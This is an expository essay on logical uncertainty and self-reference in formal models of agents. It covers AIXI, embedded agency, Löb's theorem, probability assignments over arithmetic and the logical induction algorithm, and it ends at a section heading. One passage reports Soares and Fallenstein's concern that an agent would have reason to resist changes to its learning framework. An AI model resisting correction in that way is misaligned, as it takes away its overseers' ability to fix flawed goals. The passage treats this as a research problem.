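# Logical uncertainty and self-reference in formal models of optimising agents

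## What standard models of an agent leave out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a program whose code one has read but not run. Self-reference arises when a program, theory or reasoner describes itself. Both are old topics in logic and the philosophy of probability, and both arise in the study of optimising agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An agent that is part of the world it acts on needs beliefs about computations it cannot finish, and the agent is itself one of those computations. Much of the formal work on such agents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and uses theorems that logicians proved decades earlier.

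### An agent outside its world

The usual theory of rational choice starts with a set of actions, a set of states the world might be in, a prior probability P(s) for each state, and a utility u(a, s) for the outcome of action a in state s. The expected utility of an action is the sum of P(s) × u(a, s) over all states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarises the rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility." Suppose a bet costs $4 and pays $10 if a fair coin landed heads. Its expected value is 0.5 × $10 − $4 = $1, so an agent that cares only about money takes it. If the agent glimpses the coin first, it revises P(s) by Bayes' theorem and recalculates the expected utilities.

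The theory takes u(a, s) as given. It assumes that the agent can work out the outcome of each action in each state, however long the calculation takes, and that the agent is not uncertain about its own reasoning.

AIXI is the most general form of this model. It rests on a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting any sequence a computer program could generate. The prior gives every program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and the probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. This favours short explanations but gives every computable sequence a nonzero probability at the start. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined this prior with sequential decision theory. In AIXI the programs represent possible environments, which take the agent's actions as input and output its observations and rewards. At each step AIXI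 discards the programs that don't match its past observations and rewards, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, averaging over the remaining programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average under Solomonoff's prior, although one may earn more in a particular environment. No program can compute AIXI, because that would require determining what every program outputs, including programs that run forever.

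AIXI is also separate from everything it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be altered by anything in the game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the same comparison to contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given input. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change, with no screen or controller between them, and is made of the same material as everything else in it. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can think about herself and change herself, and her choice of action is itself a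 fact about the world.

Emmy is an embedded agent, whereas AIXI models an agent like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. This difference matters when the world contains a second AIXI because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, such an environment falls outside the class that AIXI considers.

### Empirical and logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. Uncertainty is empirical if the output depends on an input the observer hasn't seen, such as the result of a hidden coin toss. Thinking cannot remove this uncertainty, because someone has to look at the coin. An observer has logical uncertainty when they know the program but have not done the calculation, for example when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even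 or odd. They can reduce this uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything more.

Suppose the $4 bet now pays $10 if that digit is even. Someone with no computer and only a minute to decide would sensibly treat the digit like the coin and value the payout at $5. Under the standard theory, the agent must instead value the payout at its correct amount, either $10 or nothing.

The laws of probability require every true statement about a digit of pi to have probability 1. Let φ be such a statement. Since φ is a truth of arithmetic, there is no possibility in which 1+1=2 holds and φ fails, so 1+1=2 implies φ. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because every possibility that counts towards A also counts towards B. So P(φ) is at least P(1+1=2), which is 1, and the negation of φ has probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of this difficulty back at least to the statistician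 I. J. Good in 1950.

Which mathematical truths get probability 1 depends on what counts as a possibility. If possibilities are ways the world could be, every truth of arithmetic holds in all of them and gets probability 1. Logicians often use a looser notion, in which a possibility is any complete and consistent way of marking sentences true or false. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) credit this notion to Haim Gaifman in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. If these markings must also respect the axioms of arithmetic, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A claim about a digit of pi still gets probability 0 or 1, because running a program that computes the digit amounts to a proof from the axioms.

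Standard models assume that an agent already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Such an agent would have no use for a calculator, because no calculation could change its probabilities. The law that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B can be weakened to apply only once the agent has proved the implication, but then something else has to determine the probabilities before the agent finds the proof.

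There is some dispute about what kind of failure it is when people miss a consequence of what they know. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, sets aside the easy cases, such as someone who cannot say how many faces a dodecahedron has because they don't know what the word means. A harder case is a chess player who overlooks a mate in two. The player knew where every piece could go and would learn no new facts from an explanation of the blunder. Schwarz concludes that the problem is one of access to information. He doubts that it helps to give some probability to an "impossible world" in which the move was safe, since it is unclear what would happen in that world, such as whether the bishop would be unable to move. He prefers models that divide a mind into separate compartments, but these do not explain why people can combine two or three facts and not seven or eight.

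Formal work on agents mostly assigns probabilities to sentences without addressing how a mind stores them, an approach Schwarz distrusts. This is a simplification, though a smaller one for a program than for a person, because a programmer can choose the storage format. An embedded agent still needs some way to handle logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein observe that predicting the result of a plan or the effect of running some software involves it, and an agent smaller than its world can never settle such questions by simulating the whole world.

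### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. Its sentences are about numbers, which can encode text. For example, if we give each symbol a number, we can encode a string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 5 and 2 as 2³ × 3⁵ × 5² = 48,600, and factorising the code gives the string back. Other schemes work equally well. The notation ⌜A⌝ means the code of the sentence A.

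A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it has a code too, and a machine can check it line by line. PA therefore has a formula Prf(n, m) that is true when n encodes a proof of the sentence with code m, and PA can prove every true instance of it and refute every false one. For the provability operator □, □A abbreviates "there is a number n such that Prf(n, ⌜A⌝)". Checking a given proof always ends, but searching for one ends only if a proof exists. When a program halts, its run can also be written as a finite list, in this case of machine states, so PA can state "this program returns 5" and prove it whenever it is true.

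Self-reference needs one more technique, which is easiest to see in English. Anyone who obeys the following instruction prints the instruction itself: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". A program can use the same technique, known as quining, to print its own source code or pass it to another routine, such as a search for proofs about what the program will do. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to write an agent and a universe that each refer to the other.

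The corresponding result for sentences is the diagonal lemma. Given any formula C(x), let D(x) be the formula "C holds of the code of the sentence obtained by putting the number x into the formula with code x". Let d be the code of D(x), and let B be the sentence D(d). Then B means that C holds of the code of the sentence obtained by putting d into the formula with code d. That formula is D(x), so the sentence obtained is D(d), which is B. PA therefore proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝).

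Almost everything in later work on agents and proofs uses only three facts about the box. Write ⊢ A for "PA proves A".

- P1: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- P2: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: ⊢ □A → □□A.

P1 holds because PA can check any particular proof. P2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A needs only one more line to become a proof of B. P3 is P1 proved inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work according to the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. The list does not include □A → A, the principle that whatever has a proof is true.

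Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The proof starts from the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence G with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, so that G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Within PA, if □G holds, then □□G holds by P3. But G implies ¬□G, so by P1 and P2 there is also a proof of ¬□G. Proofs of □G and ¬□G together give a proof of a contradiction, written □⊥. Hence ⊢ □G → □⊥, or equivalently ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA proved ¬□⊥, the formal statement of its consistency, it would also prove ¬□G, and therefore G. By P1 it would then prove □G as well, and so be inconsistent.

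Someone convinced that PA is consistent can add ¬□⊥ as a new axiom, but the stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency, and neither can any theory made by repeating the step. PA also cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA, which matters for agents that act on proofs. This is because a contradiction implies everything, so a proof that some sentence has no proof would also show that PA is consistent.

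### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability (⊢ H ↔ □H), whereas Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving the more general theorem that if ⊢ □S → S, then ⊢ S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true of the natural numbers. So □S → S, meaning that if PA proves S then S is true, holds for every sentence S. This is a modest claim about PA's reliability, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only for the sentences S that it already proves.

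The proof resembles a paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces truth with provability, which turns the paradox into a theorem. Assume ⊢ □S → S. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

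1. ⊢ L ↔ (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ L → (□L → S), one half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □(L → (□L → S)), from line 2 by P1.
4. ⊢ □L → □(□L → S), from line 3 by P2.
5. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □S), from line 4 by P2.
6. ⊢ □L → □□L, by P3.
7. ⊢ □L → □S, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ □S → S, the assumption.
9. ⊢ □L → S, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ⊢ L, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. ⊢ □L, from line 10 by P1.
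12. ⊢ S, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 show that, for any S, a proof of L would yield a proof of S. The argument doesn't use the assumption until line 8. Line 9 is exactly the condition to which L is equivalent, so L follows at line 10, even though that step seems unjustified.

Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, since ⊢ □H → H is half of its definition. Gödel's second theorem is the case where S is a contradiction, ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency it would prove ⊥. PA can also carry out the argument internally, which gives ⊢ □(□S → S) → □S, the form that later proofs use most.

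Löb's theorem implies that an agent reasoning in PA cannot prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. It also implies that the agent can prove a statement S by proving only that if S is provable, then S is true. When S is about the agent's own action, this can lead to surprising behaviour, some of it useful and some disastrous. In his introduction to the subject, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem appears often in MIRI's papers because it is a basic example of the self-reference that occurs when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

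### Four tasks for an embedded agent

Alexei never has to reason about unproved facts, but Emmy constantly does. She needs degrees of belief in mathematical statements that improve as she thinks and are good enough to bet on before she has a proof.

The facts an agent reasons about include its own actions. A deterministic agent in a given situation will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to compare that action with others it will not take. If it already knows which action it will take, it assigns the others probability zero, and the usual formula for their expected utility divides zero by zero.

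An agent may also build successors or rewrite itself, which amounts to much the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein describe what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge: a parent agent that could work out in advance everything its successor would do would not have built anything smarter than itself. The parent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds. The most natural grounds would be that the successor reasons as the parent does and that the parent's reasoning is sound, but Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to proving that the parent's reasoning is sound.

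Finally, standard models leave out the people who built the agent, who may have chosen its prior and goals badly. AIXI does not model where its prior came from. Soares and Fallenstein ask what sort of reasoning would suit an agent that regards itself as incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways. They think it is not enough to make the agent uncertain about its goals and let it learn them from observation, because it would still have reason to resist changes to its learning framework, even if that framework were mistaken.

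## Probabilities for mathematical statements

### Prices for unproved sentences

Chance doesn't determine whether a particular digit of pi is even, so a probability that it is even has to describe the reasoner's uncertainty. One long-standing approach defines such probabilities through bets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, explain that de Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of trades at those prices guarantees the price-setter a loss. He proved that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

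A given digit of pi has only one possible value. If the digit is odd, someone who pays 50 cents for the ticket on "even" is certain to lose, although they have no way of knowing it. The statistician Leonard Savage noted that the usual theory requires this person to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (2012) took up this challenge in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967. He answered by requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the person learns that A implies B. I. J. Good had also let probabilities change through thought alone, and later called them dynamic probabilities.

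Suppose A implies B, and a reasoner who hasn't noticed this prices a ticket on A at 60 cents and a ticket on B at 30 cents. A trader who has noticed can sell the reasoner a ticket on A, buy one on B, and keep the 30 cents difference. If A is true, so is B, and the payouts cancel. If A is false, the trader owes nothing and may still collect on B. But a trader who doesn't know the implication can't tell that this trade is safe. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) develops this idea into a model of fair bets on unproved statements, in which the traders looking for a sure profit have limited computing power.

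Hacking's rule does not stop anyone from paying 99 cents for the ticket on "even" for no reason at all.

Haim Gaifman proposed a more precise version. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* repeats Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, a 17th-century mathematician who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so this belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1. In Gaifman's system, a reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and these probabilities have to be consistent only with deductions whose steps are all in the set. The system therefore allows Mersenne's error as long as the calculation that exposes it uses sentences outside his set. A reasoner with more time can use a larger set, which raises the question of what the probabilities should be when the set contains every sentence.

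### Coherence over all of arithmetic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did early work on probabilities for sentences, using a language with names and simple properties but no way to express "for all" or "there exists". Gaifman extended the idea to full first-order languages in 1964. For Peano arithmetic, an assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences is coherent if it obeys two rules.

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
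- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar laws follow. PA proves "φ or ¬φ", and φ and ¬φ are incompatible, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1 and any sentence that PA refutes has probability 0. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then φ is incompatible with ¬ψ, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) is at most 1 and P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

If PA is consistent, it cannot refute □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction, so a coherent assignment may give □⊥ a probability such as 0.3.

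Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, add a rule now known as the Gaifman condition. It sets the probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" equal to the limit of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)) as n grows. The reasoning is that if the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only objects, an existence claim amounts to an infinite "or" over them. Under this condition, P(□⊥) = 0, because for each particular n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction, so every finite "or" has probability 0.

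Gaifman and Snir were studying how opinions respond to evidence, not uncertainty about mathematics. Their language adds empirical statements, such as "toss 13 landed heads", to arithmetic, and every true sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 from the start. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, two people who give probability 0 to the same sentences will almost surely come to agree as evidence accumulates. They also found that a prior must be harder to define if it gives positive probability to a wider class of consistent sentences.

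### Sampling a theory at random

Demski points out that Solomonoff's prior fails when applied to a string of bits giving the truth values of all mathematical sentences, because nothing in the prior connects the bit for A with the bit for ¬A. His own prior samples sentences instead of programs, starting from a list that contains the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
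2. Add it to the list unless it contradicts the sentences already there.
3. Repeat forever.

P(φ) is the probability that φ ever joins the list. If PA proves φ, then φ cannot contradict the list, so it joins when it is eventually drawn, and P(φ) = 1. If φ and ψ are provably incompatible, the list never contains both, and it ends up containing "φ or ψ" exactly when it ends up containing one of them, so their probabilities add. The prior is therefore coherent. It also gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, because any such sentence might be the first one drawn.

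No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because that would require determining that no contradiction will ever appear. Demski's approximation searches for contradictions for a limited time t after each draw and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. A run ends when A or ¬A is on the list. The program then increases t and starts again. Any contradiction can be found in finite time, so runs that depend on an undetected one become rarer, and the share of runs that end in A converges to P(A). If a proof of A is too long to find within t, the program treats A like any other open sentence and assesses it by how well it fits with the other sentences.

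But the prior handles statistical evidence badly. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, written after a MIRI workshop in December 2013, credits the problem to Paul Christiano. If a reasoner learns only that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated sentences φ(1), φ(2), ... are true, it should give each a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead in effect flips a fair coin for each sentence it draws, until it has made about 2 × 10^99 choices and used up the 10^99 false ones allowed. It then has to make all the remaining sentences true. Because it tends to draw short sentences first, φ(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(c) for any huge number c with a short description.

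This is a serious fault in a prior meant for logical uncertainty, because most of what anyone knows about a remote digit of pi is how often the digits already computed are even. The workshop's most promising repair was to condition instead on the statement that φ(i) is true 90% of the time when it is drawn using the prior's own weighting, which favours short sentences. The language would then need a way to refer to the prior's weights.

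### Learning that something holds for every number

Demski also concedes that, under his prior, seeing more instances of a generalisation does not make its probability approach 1. A first-order theory can contain ψ(0), ψ(1) and every later instance, along with the negation of ∀x ψ(x), and still be consistent.

Under the Gaifman condition, verifying enough instances of a generalisation with nonzero prior probability brings its probability close to 1. Suppose "ψ(x) for all x" starts with probability 0.01. After the reasoner verifies the first n instances, the generalisation's probability is 0.01 divided by the prior probability that all n hold. Under the condition, that divisor falls towards 0.01 as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1. Without the condition, the divisor might level off at 0.02, and no number of instances would raise the generalisation's probability above one half.

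In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and three co-authors built a prior that agrees with deductive logic where it applies and allows evidence to confirm universal statements. The prior satisfies both the Gaifman condition and what they call the Cournot condition, which requires a probability above 0 for every sentence that is true in some world where every object has a name. One way to satisfy both is to list all such sentences, choose for each a world of this kind in which it is true, and give the worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is then the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

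No program can find those worlds, and for arithmetic no program can even approximate the result. This follows from a theorem that Will Sawin and Demski proved at a workshop in July 2013 and MIRI released the following year. The theorem concerns Π1 and Π2 sentences. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a program can check each instance, for example "this program never halts". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", for example "this program halts on every input". If computable probabilities converge to a coherent assignment that gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1, then they converge to arbitrarily low values on some true Π2 sentences.

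The diagonal lemma gives a short proof. Let P₁, P₂, … be the computable stages and P their limit. Choose a small threshold, such as 0.01, and let φ be a sentence equivalent to "for every m there is an n greater than m such that Pₙ(φ) < 0.01".

Suppose φ is false. Then Pₙ(φ) is at least 0.01 from some stage m onwards, so its limit P(φ) is at least 0.01. But "Pₙ(φ) is at least 0.01 for every n greater than m" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability is 1. This sentence implies ¬φ, so P(φ) = 0, which is a contradiction. Therefore φ is true, which means that Pₙ(φ) is below 0.01 for infinitely many n and its limit P(φ) is at most 0.01.

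If the axioms of arithmetic are taken as known, the prior of Hutter and his co-authors gives probability 1 to every true Π1 or Π2 sentence, because each instance of such a sentence is provable. By the theorem, no computable sequence can converge to this prior. The theorem does not apply to Demski's prior, because it gives some true Π1 sentences a probability below 1. For example, it gives the statement that PA is consistent a probability below 1, since the process may draw □⊥ first.

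### No program computes a coherent assignment

Demski's prior can be approximated but not computed, and no other coherent assignment P over PA can be computed either. Computing P here means returning, for any sentence and any margin of error, a number within that margin of P's value for that sentence.

Suppose a program could compute P(φ) to within 1/4 for any sentence φ. Let D be the procedure that runs this program on φ and outputs "yes" if the answer is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. D always halts, and it outputs "yes" for every sentence that PA proves, because those have probability 1, and "no" for every sentence that PA refutes.

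No such D can exist if PA is consistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B equivalent to "D outputs 'no' on B". If D outputs "no" on B, PA can prove that it does, because the run is finite. PA then proves B, so D should have output "yes". If D outputs "yes", PA can prove that too. PA then refutes B, so D should have output "no".

A program that supplied only lower bounds, rising towards P(φ), would not avoid this. Running it on ¬φ would give lower bounds on 1 − P(φ), and therefore upper bounds on P(φ). One could then compute P from the two kinds of bound.

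Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove these limits in a different way and relate them to an older debate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities a learning machine could use. The language must therefore include at least the language of arithmetic, and the probabilities must be computable or close to it.

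They show that no assignment satisfying the Gaifman condition can meet the second demand. Suppose a sentence has the form "there is an x such that ψ(x)", where a program can check ψ. If the sentence is true, PA proves it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance, so every finite disjunction of its instances has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the sentence. The negations of these sentences therefore also have probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Repeating the argument with one more quantifier each time extends this result to the whole language. So the only coherent assignment over PA that satisfies the condition gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood.

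Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths. If True(x) were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. The collapsed probabilities are therefore not even definable in arithmetic, and definability is a much weaker requirement than computability.

Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and proposed calling a probability definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences, because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that a definable prior would then cover only sentences without any substantial arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of a rich language. They also prove that the Gaifman condition follows from considering only worlds whose sole objects are the ordinary numbers. Dropping the condition therefore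 requires dropping that restriction too, and defining coherence by what PA proves, as in the two rules above.

### Values that settle only in the limit

Without the Gaifman condition, Mercier and colleagues find coherent assignments that are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses for each sentence that converges to its probability. Their construction goes through all sentences in order and keeps each one unless PA and the sentences already kept refute it, in which case it keeps the negation. A program can approximate this construction by assuming that no refutation exists and revising when it finds one. Its decision about each sentence changes only finitely many times.

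Giving every kept sentence probability 1 and all others 0 is coherent, but no evidence could change such an assignment. Averaging several different assignments of this kind gives one that evidence can change. For example, a run that starts with □⊥ could get weight 0.3, and a run that starts with ¬□⊥ could get weight 0.7.

Mercier and colleagues don't think this is enough for a finite reasoner. The program always has a current guess, but the reasoner cannot tell how far it is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Conditional probabilities have the same problem, since each is a ratio of two unconditional ones. Mercier and colleagues also reject the comparison with statistics, where scientists routinely rely on methods that are only guaranteed to work as the sample grows. Statisticians have results on how fast a method converges, and sensible scientists trust it on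 finite data only if the rate is reasonable.

No program can compute how fast the guesses converge to P. If a program could work out how many steps are enough to bring every guess within a given margin of P, running the guesses for that many steps would compute P, but P is not computable.

They show that the reasoner can have no general error bound. I don't think it follows that the guesses are useless. A chess program's evaluation of a position usually has no error bound either, and the program still wins games. But convergence by itself does not seem to be evidence that today's guess is any good, since one could replace the first trillion guesses with random numbers without changing the limit.

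### Giving up coherence or computability

One response to the impossibility result is to keep coherence and accept that no program can compute the probabilities. These probabilities are then an ideal, much as AIXI is, and can settle some questions about what an approximation should achieve. But an agent can act only on numbers that a program has produced in finite time, so some incoherence is unavoidable, and the practical question is what kind to allow.

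Probabilities would be easy to compute if they ignored all logical relations between sentences, but, as Mercier and colleagues note, there would then be little point in using a logical language. They suggest a compromise that requires only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" gives B probability 1. This requirement resembles Hacking's rule and has the same gap.

Partial coherence also has a less obvious drawback, which *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes. Suppose a reasoner gives A and B probability 1/2 each and treats them as independent. Learning that A implies B eliminates the case where A is true and B is false. Three equally likely cases remain, and A holds in only one, so its probability drops to 1/3. Learning that A also implies C, another independent statement with probability 1/2, lowers it to 1/5. But if B and C are theorems the reasoner hasn't proved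 yet, both implications are true whether or not A is, so they are no evidence against A. Someone who chooses which proofs to show the reasoner can push the probability of A as low as they like with more such implications, or raise it with implications whose conclusion is A.

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids this, as *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains. It uses Demski's sampling process but checks only for contradictions in propositional logic, which a program can always detect by going through the possible truth values. The reasoner treats the sentences it has been shown as the beginning of the random sequence. Any sentence that is consistent with them has some fixed chance of coming next, so nobody can push its probability below that chance. The probabilities converge to an assignment that is coherent over PA, although they are not coherent at any finite time.

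Giving up coherence at finite times is therefore the better of the two options for an agent that has to act, although Eisenstat's prior does not by itself solve the problem of the 90% statistic. The prices of logical inductors also become coherent only in the limit, but logical inductors add the requirement that no efficiently computable trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits from those prices along the way.

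## Logical induction

De Finetti's test for coherent prices involves betting against them, and anyone who still has theorems to discover can fail it. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the test by considering only traders that a reasonably fast program can run, and by failing prices only if one of these traders can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited. A sequence of prices that passes this relaxed test, called the logical induction criterion, is a logical inductor.

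### The criterion in full

Time is divided into days numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day, a program called the deductive process outputs a finite list of theorems, which includes all the theorems it output before. For Peano arithmetic (PA), the list for day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 means the reasoner is 75% confident that φ is true. The reasoner must buy or sell at the published price as many shares as a trader wants. A program must be able to compute the prices, but it may be very slow.

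A trader writes an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two shares of ψ". Selling a share means receiving its price now and owing $1 if the sentence is true. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write the order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The quantities can depend on prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader might order 10 × (0.7 − p) shares of φ, where p is today's price, so it buys one share at a price of 0.6 and sells one at 0.8. This dependence must be continuous, which means a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

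Continuity matters because a sentence can refer to its own price. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ equivalent to "today's price of χ is below 0.50". Traders should buy χ if its price is below 0.50, since it is then true, and otherwise sell it, since it is then false. A trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 0.50 would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must make no trade at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

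The criterion also needs a way to value shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it assigns true to every theorem published by day n and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contradict arithmetic in ways that those theorems do not yet reveal.

In each plausible world, a trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. The trader exploits the prices if, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, these totals never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

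Under this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can neither prove nor refute φ or ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, which costs $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", in every plausible world at least one holding is worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

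### An algorithm that meets it

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three components, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices that one given trader cannot beat. A trader that deals in a single sentence orders T(p) shares at price p, with negative numbers for sales. We can define a rule that moves each price p to p + T(p), or to the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result would fall outside that range. This rule is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, so it leaves at least one price unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the same for any finite number of sentences.

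The rule leaves p unchanged only in three cases. The trader may order nothing. It may buy at a price of 1, paying $1 for a share worth at most $1. Or it may sell at a price of 0, receiving nothing for a share on which it may owe $1. The trader cannot make a profit in any world in any of these cases. The fixed point is 0.7 for the trader that orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares, and 1 for a trader that buys one share whatever the price.

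A fixed point may include irrational prices, so MarketMaker searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the order for day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These gains total less than $1 over all days.

The remaining task is to combine infinitely many efficient traders into one. If their orders were simply added together, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Budgeter therefore gives a trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b in any plausible world. If the trader's losses would have stayed below b anyway, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.

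TradingFirm lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cancelling the order if the program overruns. Trader number k joins on day k, so the firm handles only finitely many traders each day. For every whole number b, the firm limits each trader's orders so that they can lose at most $b. It multiplies trader k's limited order by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results over all k and b to get its own order. The firm can therefore lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b), which is $2. If some trader exploits the prices, one of its budgets b is large enough to leave its orders unchanged. The firm then receives a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit and loses at most $2 on everything else, so it exploits the prices too.

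Each day the algorithm computes the firm's order and passes it to MarketMaker, which sets the prices. The firm's total gain always stays below $1, so the firm does not exploit these prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### Pricing theorems before their proofs arrive

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Each φₙ has a proof in PA that traces the program's run on input n, but these runs quickly become very long, so the proof may not appear until long after day n. Suppose the reasoner always assigns φₙ probability 0.40 on day n.

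A trader can buy a share of one φₙ, wait for its proof, and then buy a share of the φₙ on offer that day. It can detect the proof by running the deductive process itself, as far as its time limit allows.

| Event | Lowest value in a plausible world | Highest value in a plausible world |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a share for $0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| The proof appears | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Buys a second share for $0.40 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
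| The second proof appears | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| The hundredth proof appears | $60 | $60 |

The trader never risks more than 40 cents and its profit has no limit, so it exploits these prices. A logical inductor can therefore price φₙ at 0.40 or less on day n only finitely often. The argument also works at 0.99, where the trader earns one cent per share. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader reduces them gradually to zero as the price approaches its cut-off.) So Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs take. This holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down. Since φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on is also such a sequence, the price of the n²th sentence on day n also tends to 1.

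### Pricing remote digits of pi

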